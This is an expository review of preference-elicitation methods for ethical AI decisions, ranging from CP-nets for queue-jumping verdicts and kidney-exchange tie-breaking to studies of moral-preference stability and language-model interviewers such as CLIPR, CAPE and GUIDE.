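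The network has no arrow from the queue-jumper's own welfare to the verdict, and Awad and colleagues conclude that participants generally considered only the burden on others. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 89% who would let the diabetic go first and the 21% who would do the same for someone who just wants a sandwich. The tests could easily miss a factor that varies mainly between scenarios, because they compared participants who had judged the same scenario and so had read about the same need.

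### How well the network predicts verdicts

The prediction task was to guess a participant's verdict from the place, the reason and that participant's own ratings. The simpler of two SEP-nets, SEP-Table, works as follows:

1. For each scenario, it divides every rating scale into four ranges and records the most common verdict among earlier participants in each range.
2. It looks up the new participant's ratings on six scales, leaving out the queue-jumper's welfare, and gets six votes.
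3. It predicts the verdict with more votes. If the votes split three to three, it uses the more common verdict for that place.

The other version, SEP-SVM, replaces the ranges with support vector machines (SVMs), a standard method for sorting cases into two classes. Awad and colleagues compared both versions with four general-purpose methods, all with default settings, and tested each on answers it had not been trained on.

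| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.7% |
| XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees | 78.7% |
| SEP-SVM | 78.3% |
| Random forest | 76.5% |
| VORACE, an ensemble of 100 neural networks | 71.7% |
| A single SVM for all scenarios | 71.2% |

According to the 2024 abstract, the preference-based approach captures the judgements more accurately than standard methods. Awad and colleagues are more specific in a 2025 summary with the same title, where they report that SEP-Table matches XGBoost's accuracy and takes less time to train.

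Data in the paper's appendix imply that a program that ignored the ratings and always gave the majority verdict for the scenario would be right about 72% of the time, though the paper doesn't make this comparison. The ratings therefore add about seven percentage points, and two of the general-purpose methods did no better than this program.

The paper doesn't report a logistic regression, the usual way to predict a yes-or-no answer from ratings. A regression would multiply each rating by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. The main advantage of the SEP-nets seems to be that they treat each reason separately, since SEP-SVM did about seven points better than the single SVM. But a regression with separate weights for each scenario could do that too. Awad and colleagues' stated aim was to predict graded judgements, yet SEP-Table gives only a verdict, whereas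 a regression would give a probability.

A network does show which variables affect the verdict, so a designer can inspect or remove an arrow. It could also represent several linked decisions, such as whether to let someone in and whether to ask the people behind first. But the network here has only one yes-or-no preference variable, so each scenario offers just two alternatives and there are no further comparisons to derive from the CP-net.

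SEP-Table also needs earlier verdicts on every reason, so it cannot predict verdicts on a new one. The researchers wanted to model people's ability to judge new reasons. The 2025 summary reports no new experiments. The data behind *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (2024) are public, so other researchers could test a regression on them, or hold back whole scenarios to see which methods predict verdicts on unfamiliar cases.

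### One network for preferences and another for ethics

Predicting what people find acceptable doesn't settle what a program should do when its user wants something unacceptable. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, propose giving the program two CP-nets, one for the user's preferences and one for ethical priorities. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe the procedure:

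1. The program measures the distance between the orderings that the two nets produce. If it is below a threshold, the user's own preferences decide.
2. Otherwise, the program goes down the user's ordering until it finds a compromise. A second threshold sets how far that decision may be from the ethical priorities.

*CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) defines the distance between two nets as a sum over every pair of alternatives. A pair adds 0 if both nets order it the same way or both leave it incomparable, and 1 if they order it in opposite ways. A pair that only one net orders adds a penalty p, which is at least 0.5 and less than 1.

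As an example, suppose a driver is choosing a speed and a route home. She prefers speeding to keeping to the limit, and the street past the school to the ring road, because it is shorter. The ethical net prefers keeping to the limit on either route. If she speeds, it prefers the ring road, where there are no children. If she keeps to the limit, it prefers the school street, because a shorter drive burns less fuel. The ethical ranking is therefore

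limit, school ≻ limit, ring ≻ speeding, ring ≻ speeding, school

The driver's first choice is speeding past the school, and her last is keeping to the limit on the ring road. Her net leaves the other two alternatives incomparable, while the ethical net orders them. Of the remaining five pairs, the two nets order four in opposite ways and agree on one, the choice of route within the speed limit. If p is 0.5, the total is 4.5, and dividing by the six pairs gives a distance of 0.75. *CPMETRIC* divides by the number of alternatives instead, which would give 1.125, outside the intended range of 0 to 1.

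If the first threshold is 0.4, the driver's preferences are too far from the ethical net, and the program looks for a compromise. For the second threshold, a simple way to measure a single decision is to count the alternatives that rank higher in the ethical net. If at most one may rank higher, the program rejects speeding past the school, which has three above it, and speeding on the ring road, which has two. It accepts keeping to the limit past the school. If the threshold were two, it could also accept speeding on the ring road, and the outcome would depend on which of the driver's two incomparable alternatives the program tried first.

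### What the distance hides

A single number doesn't show which pairs the two nets disagree about. Imagine two other drivers who both keep to the limit past the school and speed on the ring road. One always prefers the ring road, and the other always prefers the school street. From best to worst, their rankings are:

- First driver: speeding, ring ≻ limit, ring ≻ limit, school ≻ speeding, school
- Second driver: limit, school ≻ speeding, school ≻ speeding, ring ≻ limit, ring

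Each ranking reverses three of the six pairs in the ethical net, so both are at a distance of 0.5 from it. But the first driver's favourite alternative is speeding on the ring road, while the second driver's is the ethically best one. If the threshold is above 0.5, the program lets the first driver speed, and if it is below 0.5, the program treats the second driver's preferences as too unethical. Checking each driver's favourite alternative directly would avoid both mistakes.

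The distance also counts every reversed pair equally. A disagreement about fuel adds as much to the total as one about speeding past a school, because CP-nets don't record how much worse one alternative is than another.

The distance is also hard to calculate. Ten yes-or-no features give 523,776 pairs of alternatives, and checking dominance for even one pair can be difficult. Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate the distance directly from two CP-nets. In tests on randomly generated nets with three to seven features, it was faster and more accurate than the best earlier approximation. But when the distance is near a threshold, a small error can change whether the decision follows the user's preferences.

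Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues report that in their experiments, following the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions, measured by the user's own preferences. This measure doesn't show whether people would find the resulting decisions ethical.

In a set of slides, Rossi sketches a stricter alternative that merges the two nets and gives priority to the moral one, so preferences count only where they are consistent with it. In the driving example, the ethical net ranks every pair of alternatives, which would leave the driver no say. Under this scheme, whoever writes the ethical net gives users freedom by leaving alternatives unranked.

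### Who writes the ethical net

Rossi and Mattei leave open who should choose the principles, which they note differ between cultures and change over time. They want the affected communities, policy makers and experts from other fields to be consulted. Someone also has to choose the two thresholds, and that choice can matter as much as the content of the net.

Rossi and Mattei also describe a film recommender that learns from examples instead of written rules. A parent marks some films as suitable or unsuitable for a child, and the program learns one policy from these examples and another from the ratings that films receive. The designer then sets how much weight each policy gets. Marking films is easier for the parent than writing rules, but the resulting boundary is harder to inspect than a table.

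Surveys like the one on queue-jumping could supply an ethical net, but Awad and colleagues stress that their work describes what people think is right, not what is right. A table built from majority verdicts would also hide disagreement. According to the appendix, 65 participants would let the passenger with the forgotten jacket skip the airport queue and 66 would not, but the table would record only the refusal.

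### Duties that apply after a violation

The ethical net in the driving example includes a duty not to speed and a duty to take a particular road if the driver speeds anyway. Philosophers call the second a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies only once someone has broken another duty. Many contracts contain such obligations, for example to pay compensation for a late delivery.

Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, take the example of a town of cat lovers that forbids dogs. A house with a dog should have a fence, a house without one should not, and any fence should be white. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. The ideal worlds here contain no dogs and no fences, so the logic cannot express a duty to build one. A CP-net can, because it also ranks situations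 that are less than ideal:

no dog, no fence ≻ no dog, fence ≻ dog, fence ≻ dog, no fence

If a resident already has a dog, a program can treat that value as fixed, as it did when only the white jacket was clean, and recommend a white fence.

CP-nets can also distinguish what rules explicitly permit from what they merely don't forbid. The town's rules say that residents may have a cat or not, which Calegari and colleagues represent as indifference. The rules don't mention bobcats, so the net has no preference table for them, and situations with and without a bobcat are incomparable. In the example, a resident thinks he may keep his bobcat because no rule forbids it, while the mayor thinks he should have asked first. The net represents the gap in the rules but doesn't settle who is right.

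Calegari and colleagues call this work preliminary. *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets* (Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues, 2022) developed it with a more general kind of net. One weakness of the 2020 translation is that it turns every obligation into a strict preference and every strict preference into an obligation, which leaves no room for acts that are good but not required. For example, letting a stranger with a crying baby go first may be kind without being a duty.

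Permissions can also make the net inconsistent, as indifference between soups did for the diner who wanted a matching wine. If the town adds that a house with a cat should have a cat flap and a house without one should not, the net implies that a house with a cat and a flap is better than itself. Leaving the table for cats empty would remove the contradiction, but the net would then treat cats, which are expressly allowed, the same way as bobcats, which the rules don't cover.

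## Kidney allocation and the stability of moral answers

Each participant in the queue-jumping study gave one verdict per scenario, so the study could not show whether the same person would give the same verdict a week later. Preference elicitation usually assumes that they would. Researchers have tested this assumption by asking people more than once which of two patients should receive a kidney.

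### From comparisons to a tie-breaking rule

In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm searches the pool for sets of swaps that give as many patients as possible a compatible kidney. Sometimes several sets give the same number of transplants to different patients. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public opinion to choose between them:

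1. They asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to name four attributes of patients that ought to count and four that ought not to. The three that most people thought should count were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health.
2. They gave each attribute two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight patient profiles. Another 289 people chose between the two patients in each of the 28 possible pairs.
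3. They fitted a Bradley–Terry score to each profile. In this form of the logit model, the chance that a respondent chooses profile i over profile j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), where pᵢ and pⱼ are the scores.
4. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the scores. Among the solutions with that many transplants, it then picks the one with the highest total score.

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scores 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scores 0.236, so the model predicts that 81% of people would choose the healthy patient. A 30-year-old heavy drinker without cancer scores 0.103, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scores 0.003.

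These scores show how widely people agree. If every respondent favoured the healthy patient only slightly, they would all still choose him, and the gap in scores would be enormous. So the scores don't mean that saving one patient who scores 1 is worth as much as saving four who score 0.236. The survey also never asked whether to save one young patient or two old ones. For these reasons, Freedman and colleagues use the scores only to break ties.

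They ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. The algorithm matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores, but with them it matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Almost all of the difference was among patients who are hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) made very little difference, so errors in the scores would matter mainly if they changed the ranking.

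Freedman and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. Each respondent saw each pair only once. Random slips largely cancel out across 289 respondents, but a system that follows one doctor's judgement has no other people's answers to offset that doctor's slips.

### Asking the same question for two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make 60 such comparisons a day on ten days over two weeks. Six of the 60 were the same every day, but the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed the answers of the 19 and 52 who completed at least half the questions.

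The second study described each patient by years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and level of obesity. Six comparisons were repeated, each appearing twice a day. Three were easy, and participants chose the same patient more than 99% of the time. The other three divided participants. In one of these, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, has one dependent, has waited five years and is underweight. The second would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years and is obese. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time.

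On these three harder comparisons, participants went against their own more frequent choice in 12–14% of their answers. In the first study, which used only four features, the rate was 10% for the one comparison that really divided people. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%, but no individual comparison has a rate above 14.2%.

These rates may look small because they measure departures from whichever patient the participant chose more often, so they can never exceed 50%. Someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 answers would have an average rate of 41%. Given how much participants varied, two answers by the same person to the same hard question would differ about one time in five.

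The best predictor of a changed answer was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's answers and found that choices were least stable when the two patients had similar total scores, as the logit model would predict. Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On one of the hard comparisons, answers that departed from the participant's usual choice took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 seconds for the others. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, since the patients in one of the easy comparisons differed on all five features.

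This is a problem for a program that chooses its questions carefully. It learns little from comparisons with obvious answers, so it looks for close ones, which people answer least reliably.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers from each day. In the second study, models of the same person on different days agreed on 80% of all possible comparisons. Models of different people, which used the answers from all of each person's sessions, agreed on 73%. The true gap is probably wider than seven points, because each daily model was fitted to just 60 answers and so contains more fitting error. When the researchers simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error, the daily models of the same person still agreed on only 89% of comparisons.

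A larger study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and described each patient by eight features. On average, participants departed from their more frequent choice in 6–20% of answers, depending on the comparison. Two results also suggest that some people's views really changed. Models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. In three of four tests, prediction errors for the 153 people with the least stable answers and models grew with the number of questions answered since the program was trained. Random error at a constant rate would not cause this growth, although increasing fatigue might.

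### Three ways to mislead an adaptive program

Random error, a change of view and a wrong model of how someone decides can all lead a program to the wrong conclusion, but each needs a different remedy. Suppose a program is used to find how many extra years of life would outweigh one dependent child. Patient A would live longer after the transplant, and patient B has a child. The program starts with a range of 0 to 16 years and halves it with each question. This participant's threshold is five years, so she chooses A whenever he would gain more than five extra years. If she answers correctly, the program asks about 8, 4 and 6 years and narrows the range to 4 to 6.

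Suppose she misreads the first question and chooses B at 8 years. The program then asks only about values between 8 and 16 years. She truthfully chooses A at 12, 10 and 9 years, and the program puts the value of a child between 8 and 9 years. As in the earlier example of regret-based questioning, her answers don't contradict each other, so the mistake goes unnoticed. A program that asked at random would probably also have asked about 6 or 7 years, where choosing A would have contradicted her first answer.

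She can also produce the same result without making a mistake, by changing her view. Suppose she first thinks a child is worth 11 years, so she chooses B at 8 years and A at 12. She then decides a child is worth 5 years, so she chooses A at 10 and 9. The program again estimates that a child is worth between 8 and 9 years, which was never her view.

When the model is wrong, she answers perfectly and the program correctly finds that one child is worth five years to her. But its model adds another five years for each further child, while she cares only whether a patient has any children. The program therefore predicts that she would choose a parent of three over a childless patient who would gain 10 extra years, when she would choose the childless patient. More questions about patients with one child cannot reveal this error.

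Repeating old questions helps tell these problems apart. She will usually correct a random error the second time, but she will keep giving the new answer if her view has changed. If her repeated answers never change but the program still predicts new cases badly, its model is probably wrong. Giving less weight to older answers helps when her views have changed, but it also makes random errors harder to average out.

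Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated these problems with 3 to 15 features and up to 50 questions. Active learning means choosing each question based on earlier answers. One of their two active learning methods chooses the pair that its current model is least able to separate. The other, a Bayesian method, chooses the question whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the person's preferences. They compared both methods with asking random questions.

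| What goes wrong | How active learning compares with random questions |
|---|---|
| Views change, five features | The Bayesian method often recovers and does better |
| Views change after 20 or 30 questions, ten features | Both methods do about as well or worse |
| Random error in comparing the two patients | The Bayesian method still does better |
| The person's weights vary from question to question | Little or no advantage unless the variation is small |
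| The person's rule is very different from the model | Little or no advantage |

Adaptive questioning is therefore a good choice when people have steady preferences of roughly the assumed form. Otherwise, it can lose its main benefit, which is needing fewer questions. The simulations cannot show how often real people's preferences are unsteady or take a different form.

### How people explain their choices

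For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public as they worked through three comparisons each. Many of the participants' rules do not fit a weighted sum of features. Ten participants used thresholds or other transformations, such as counting one dependent the same as two. Some ignored small differences. Two thought a patient's children mattered only if the children or the patient were young. A GAI term covering both features could express that last rule, but a separate weight for each feature could not.

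One participant looked first at the years of life gained and considered dependents only if the years were close. A rule like this can produce a cycle. Suppose that "close" means a difference of less than five years:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

B beats A because the years are close and B has more dependents. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because eight years is too large a difference to ignore. No ranking of the three patients fits these answers, so no utility function does either. A program that assumes a ranking will treat at least one answer as an error, although the participant followed her rule every time.

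Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were explaining their reasons. One had said that working hours should not count, and then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their decisions. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen two of the three comparisons because earlier participants often changed their answers to them, so these numbers don't show how common such problems are in general.

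Many participants said that weighting each feature best described what they were doing, but they could not give exact weights. Like the employer in the hiring example, they knew which features mattered more but not by how much.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models also learn from pairwise comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimisation fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that both methods assume a reward or utility function represents people's preferences well. People's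 choices are usually modelled with the logit model, so the statistics are much the same as in the kidney survey, with texts in place of patients.

The same difficulties arise with reward models. If many people each compare a pair once, a large gap in scores may reflect wide agreement about a small difference. If a person follows a rule that produces cycles, the reward model cannot represent that rule.

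In the 404-person study, Keswani and colleagues adapted direct preference optimisation to the kidney comparisons and trained a separate model for each participant. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and models were both unstable than for those whose answers and models were both stable. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no training method can predict a choice that a person makes at random. The study doesn't show how consistently people compare chatbot responses, which don't come as lists of eight features.

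### Preferences, values and reasons

Even perfectly stable preferences might be the wrong thing to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, which a record of choices leaves out. For example, participants in the kidney interviews gave different reasons for favouring a patient who had waited longer. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgency, some thought of the years of suffering, and others felt that people should be served in turn. They could all make the same choices until they considered a patient who had waited longest but was in no immediate danger. A program that had learned only from the earlier choices could not predict who would still favour him.

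Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people may be unable to measure all their values on one scale. They mention CP-nets as a way to represent the incomplete preferences that result, so they do not object to compact preference languages as such. A CP-net can leave two patients incomparable, but it does not record which values conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. They accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against each other.

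Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, raise a different objection, that facts about what people prefer do not by themselves imply what anyone ought to do. Their main example is the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare. If people in some country cared less about members of a minority, a car that followed those preferences would give the minority's lives less weight. Designers who leave ethnicity out of the questions are making an ethical choice that does not come from the data. Freedman and colleagues made a similar choice when they kept only attributes that more people approved of than rejected.

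Kim and colleagues propose using ethical principles to set the conditions an action must meet, and observation to check whether it meets them. For example, respect for autonomy might require a patient's consent, and observation would show whether the patient had given it. This keeps facts and principles separate, but designers still have to choose the principles. Kim and colleagues criticise an earlier system for relying on ethicists' intuitions, partly because experts disagree. Their proposal faces a version of the same problem, because people also disagree about principles.

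A reasonable defence of preference elicitation is that choices are evidence about values, even if they are not values themselves. This holds if people form their preferences from their values, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues believe. Kim and colleagues allow that utilities fitted to people's preferences might at best be rough indicators of what is good for them. Asking people to describe their principles also has problems. When the kidney interviewers asked participants how they made decisions in general, many described the policy they would recommend instead of the method they had used. The reasons they gave while deciding particular cases were more informative.

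This defence is strongest for easy comparisons, which people answer the same way nearly every time, and weaker for close ones, where a tie-breaking rule would matter most.

Keswani and colleagues (2025) argue that when a person's preferences change, which ones a system should follow depends on why they changed. Many participants in the 404-person study came to rely on fewer features over time. The system should follow their later answers if they had worked out what mattered to them, but if they were tired, the earlier answers are better evidence of their preferences. The choices look the same in both cases, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that elicitation methods must also collect people's reasons.

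*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction helps construct preferences as well as reveal them. Following a person's latest answers may then misrepresent their longer-term commitments. It is also hard to distinguish a system that respects people's wishes from one that succeeds by changing what they want. A long survey could change a participant's preferences by accident. If 300 comparisons taught her to look at only one number instead of several features, a simple model would predict her answers more accurately because she had changed, even though it represented her original view no better.

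### Asking about values directly

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes collecting values instead of preferences. Its process, moral graph elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about how a chatbot should respond in a difficult situation. Each interview produces a values card, which describes what the person thinks is worth paying attention to in that situation. Participants then look at pairs of cards and judge whether someone who moved from the first value to the second would have become wiser. Their answers form a moral graph, in which each link connects a values card to one judged wiser for a given context.

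About 500 Americans tried this process on three deliberately divisive questions, including one about abortion advice. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not judged their value the wisest. Values based on relevant experience, such as those of women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highly, although nobody had decided in advance who counted as an expert.

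These ratings show that people accepted the process, but not that they would describe the same values a week later or that a chatbot trained on the graph would follow those values in new situations. Unlike the kidney comparisons, the cards could distinguish between two people who favour the longest-waiting patient for different reasons, and a system could use the cards to predict where the two would disagree.

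The moral graph still depends on comparisons. A link between two cards resembles a row of a CP-net, because it ranks two values in a given context. Judgements about which value is wiser can also form cycles, vary at random or change with reflection, and people may find it harder to compare two descriptions of values than two patients. To find out how stable these judgements are, researchers would have to show participants the same pairs of cards in several sessions, as Boerstler and colleagues did with patients.

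## Language models as interviewers

The interviews behind the moral graph and the proxies in the simulated auctions both depend on a language model that can question people in ordinary language. In most of the earlier methods, people choose between alternatives, give a number, or answer yes or no. The designer of such a method fixes the features in advance, so the program can work out exactly what each answer rules out.

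An ordinary sentence can carry more information. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) gives an example in which a program asks someone about cold drinks with a meal, and the person replies, "Plain or lightly sweet. Avoid caffeine after 2 pm." The reply covers two features and adds the time of day, which the question had not mentioned.

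But the sentence doesn't come with a rule for interpreting it. For instance, it doesn't settle whether this person would rather have iced tea at 3 pm or nothing. The designer of a CP-net or a goal base chooses the interpretation rule, and anyone can check it, whereas a language model's interpretation depends on billions of learned parameters that nobody can read.

Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas proposed the general approach in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). In their method, GATE, a language model asks a person open-ended questions before it acts. According to Hyk and Saisubramanian, GATE records the person's preferences only in the conversation transcript, so the model has to infer them again for every decision.

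A year later the same four researchers joined Kunal Handa and others on *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. In their system, OPEN, the language model only proposes features that might matter and puts the questions into words, while a Bayesian program tracks the user's likely weights and picks the most informative comparison. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that OPEN asks only for comparisons between pairs, and that the features a language model makes up may not predict real choices. Systems from 2026 are designed to keep the conversation while putting the preferences in a form that people can inspect or a program can calculate with.

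### Preferences stored as short rules

Hyk and Saisubramanian's system, CLIPR, turns the conversation into a numbered list of rules:

1. The developer supplies about ten example requests, each with several acceptable responses, without saying which response the user would prefer.
2. A language model looks for features that vary between these responses and that the user has not yet talked about.
3. It asks about one of them. It repeats this until it judges that it could write down the user's preferences in full, or until it has asked ten questions.
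4. It writes the rules, which then go into the prompt for every later decision.

The language model summarised the answer from the person who avoids caffeine after 2 pm as "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch; morning is fine." This changes the meaning slightly, because someone who eats lunch at noon could have coffee at 1 pm under the original statement but not under the rule. The rule is short enough for the user to notice and correct the change, which would be harder if the model misread the answer each time it made a decision.

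The list resembles a goal base with no weights or priority levels. Two other rules for the same person are "Always serve drinks cold" and "Prefer plain or lightly sweet drinks over heavily sweetened ones." If the only options are hot unsweetened tea and an iced sugary soda, the first rule favours the soda and the second favours the tea. The word "always" suggests that temperature matters more, but the language model has to choose a drink, and another model may choose differently.

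CLIPR can also revise its rules. It assumes that the user accepts or rejects each decision, and if accuracy falls well below its usual level, it may ask another question. It adopts revised rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions the user has already judged. In a test where a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, this check let through only 8 of 33 proposed revisions, and accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than without it.

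The table shows how often each method picked the action a simulated user preferred, averaged over four language models. CIPHER infers preferences from the user's corrections.

| Task | CLIPR | GATE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous requests in a kitchen | 83.3% | 64.0% | 82.8%, from examples with the right answers |
| Putting away objects in a house | 47.8% | 33.8% | 44.4%, CIPHER |
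| Fetching an object on request | 67.1% | 60.3% | 57.7%, CIPHER |

Hyk and Saisubramanian attribute the advantage over GATE to the explicit rules. But CLIPR also received feedback on its decisions, which GATE does not use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing rules. Better evidence that the rules contain real information is that many of them worked about as well when given to another model, and sometimes better than that model's own rules.

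In a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0% of situations like those in its examples, and GATE in 69.5%. In unfamiliar situations, CLIPR chose correctly in 87.3% and GATE in 85.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences accurately.

### A first guess before any answers

A new user hasn't answered any questions yet, so a Bayesian program's first recommendation depends entirely on its prior. That prior usually comes from earlier users, whom a new service doesn't have. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) takes the prior from a language model instead.

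They describe a traveller to the model and ask how many Swiss francs that person would pay to save an hour, rather than asking for utility weights, which have no natural unit. Suppose the model answers 30. A minute is then worth half a franc, and the utility of a journey falls by 1 for each franc and by 0.5 for each minute. A train that costs 15 francs less but takes 40 minutes longer gains 15 points and loses 20, so the program predicts that the traveller will reject it if nothing else differs. These weights become the centre of a bell-shaped prior, and each choice the traveller makes updates the prior through the logit model.

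Agentic-Priors doesn't choose questions. Arcanjo and colleagues tested it on choices that real people had already made in seven datasets, with 100 test users in each. Six come from surveys about hypothetical choices, such as which car, beer or credit card to pick. The seventh records actual trips in London.

Before seeing any of a person's choices, the program predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately with the prior from Agentic-Priors than with a prior centred on zero. The largest gain, from 21.6% to 61.9%, was for the London trips. Guessing at random among the four means of travel would have been right 25% of the time, so part of that gain comes from a baseline that was worse than chance. Agentic-Priors was more accurate than AutoElicit, another way of getting a prior from a language model, on three datasets and less accurate on one.

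Arcanjo and colleagues also worked out how many people a company would have to survey to get an equally good prior. On a score that penalises confident mistakes, it would need between about six and 40 people, depending on the dataset. On plain accuracy, it would need about six at most, except on the beer dataset, where it would need about 65. A company that can survey 50 customers should usually do that instead.

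The language model contributed mostly general knowledge about the choice and little about the individual. On four of the seven datasets, the predictions were more accurate when the model received no description of the person. For American car buyers, accuracy was 56.5% without details such as age and income, and 52.3% with them. The details improved accuracy on the beer dataset and both travel datasets.

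The model's guesses were also far too confident. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each quantity, they had to make the ranges about 16 times wider before the program learned from choices as fast as it did with a fixed spread. They therefore set the spread themselves and used the language model only for the centre. Such a narrow prior could also keep a system that chooses its own questions from asking useful ones.

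### Choosing questions for a new user

If complete profiles of earlier users are available, a program can learn which preferences tend to go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) applies this to the style of a chatbot's answers. A physical therapist who asks how to treat back pain may want anatomical detail and evidence, while a patient may want simple instructions, and neither is likely to say so at the start. The paper's system, CAPE, considers 15 possible criteria for each task, such as humour or formal definitions. A typical user cares about only two to four of them, and CAPE is allowed to ask five questions.

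One version of CAPE assumes that users fall into a few types. Suppose half of earlier users were casual readers and half were formal readers, and that 80% of the casual readers but only 10% of the formal readers wanted a conversational tone. A new user who wants that tone is a casual reader with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. If 70% of casual readers and 5% of formal readers like humour, knowing which tone she wants raises the probability that she likes humour from 37.5% to about 63%, even though the program has not asked her about it.

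The program can choose the question whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the user's underlying type. In an example from the paper, two users ask why someone might walk to work. The program first asks both whether they want a conversational tone. It then asks the user who does about humour, and the user who doesn't about formal definitions.

Bose and colleagues used simulated users to compare CAPE with a language model they had trained to ask questions. They trained it by reinforcement learning, using only a score for its final answer. They also included a baseline that asks nothing and assumes everyone has average preferences. On the scale below, 0 is an answer written with no information about the user and 100 is one written with the user's full profile.

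| Subject | Average preferences, no questions | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Competition mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social reasoning | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |

CAPE is the best of the three in every subject, but its five questions add only four to six points to the score of the average profile, which uses no questions. The trained interviewer did worse than asking no questions in three of the four subjects. In mathematics, it asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

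Choosing questions carefully accounts for little of CAPE's success, since five chosen questions did about as well as six random ones. When the researchers removed the correlations between preferences, extra questions barely helped. The version they tested has about 12,000 parameters, compared with eight billion in the trained language model. Users rate criteria from a fixed list and a language model writes only the final answer, so CAPE is hardly a conversational system. Its result suggests that good data about earlier users can matter more than a fluent interviewer.

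GUIDE, a system by Tiwari and colleagues that recommends investment portfolios, combines this kind of calculation with freer questions. Each preference dimension, such as risk tolerance, is a weighted combination of measured features, including volatility and the share of bonds. The program keeps 200 guesses about how much the investor cares about each dimension and updates the probability of each guess after every answer. It also stores rules that can either exclude a portfolio or count against it.

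GUIDE can ask the investor to compare two portfolios, compare two dimensions, confirm a rule, or say whether a new dimension matters. When she writes in her own words, a language model scores her statement on every dimension, so "I love volatility" counts as evidence of high risk tolerance. The program limits how much a single statement can change its estimates. Its starting estimates come from a national survey of American investors. A developer can edit or reject each rule the program derives from the survey.

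In the tests, Claude Sonnet 5 played five kinds of investor, each with a hidden utility function over 75 portfolios. After the opening message and one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL, another Bayesian method. After five questions it was 0.038, more than 90% below both. GUIDE had a smaller advantage over ordinary language models that just interviewed the investor. It reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five kinds of investor and was competitive for the rest.

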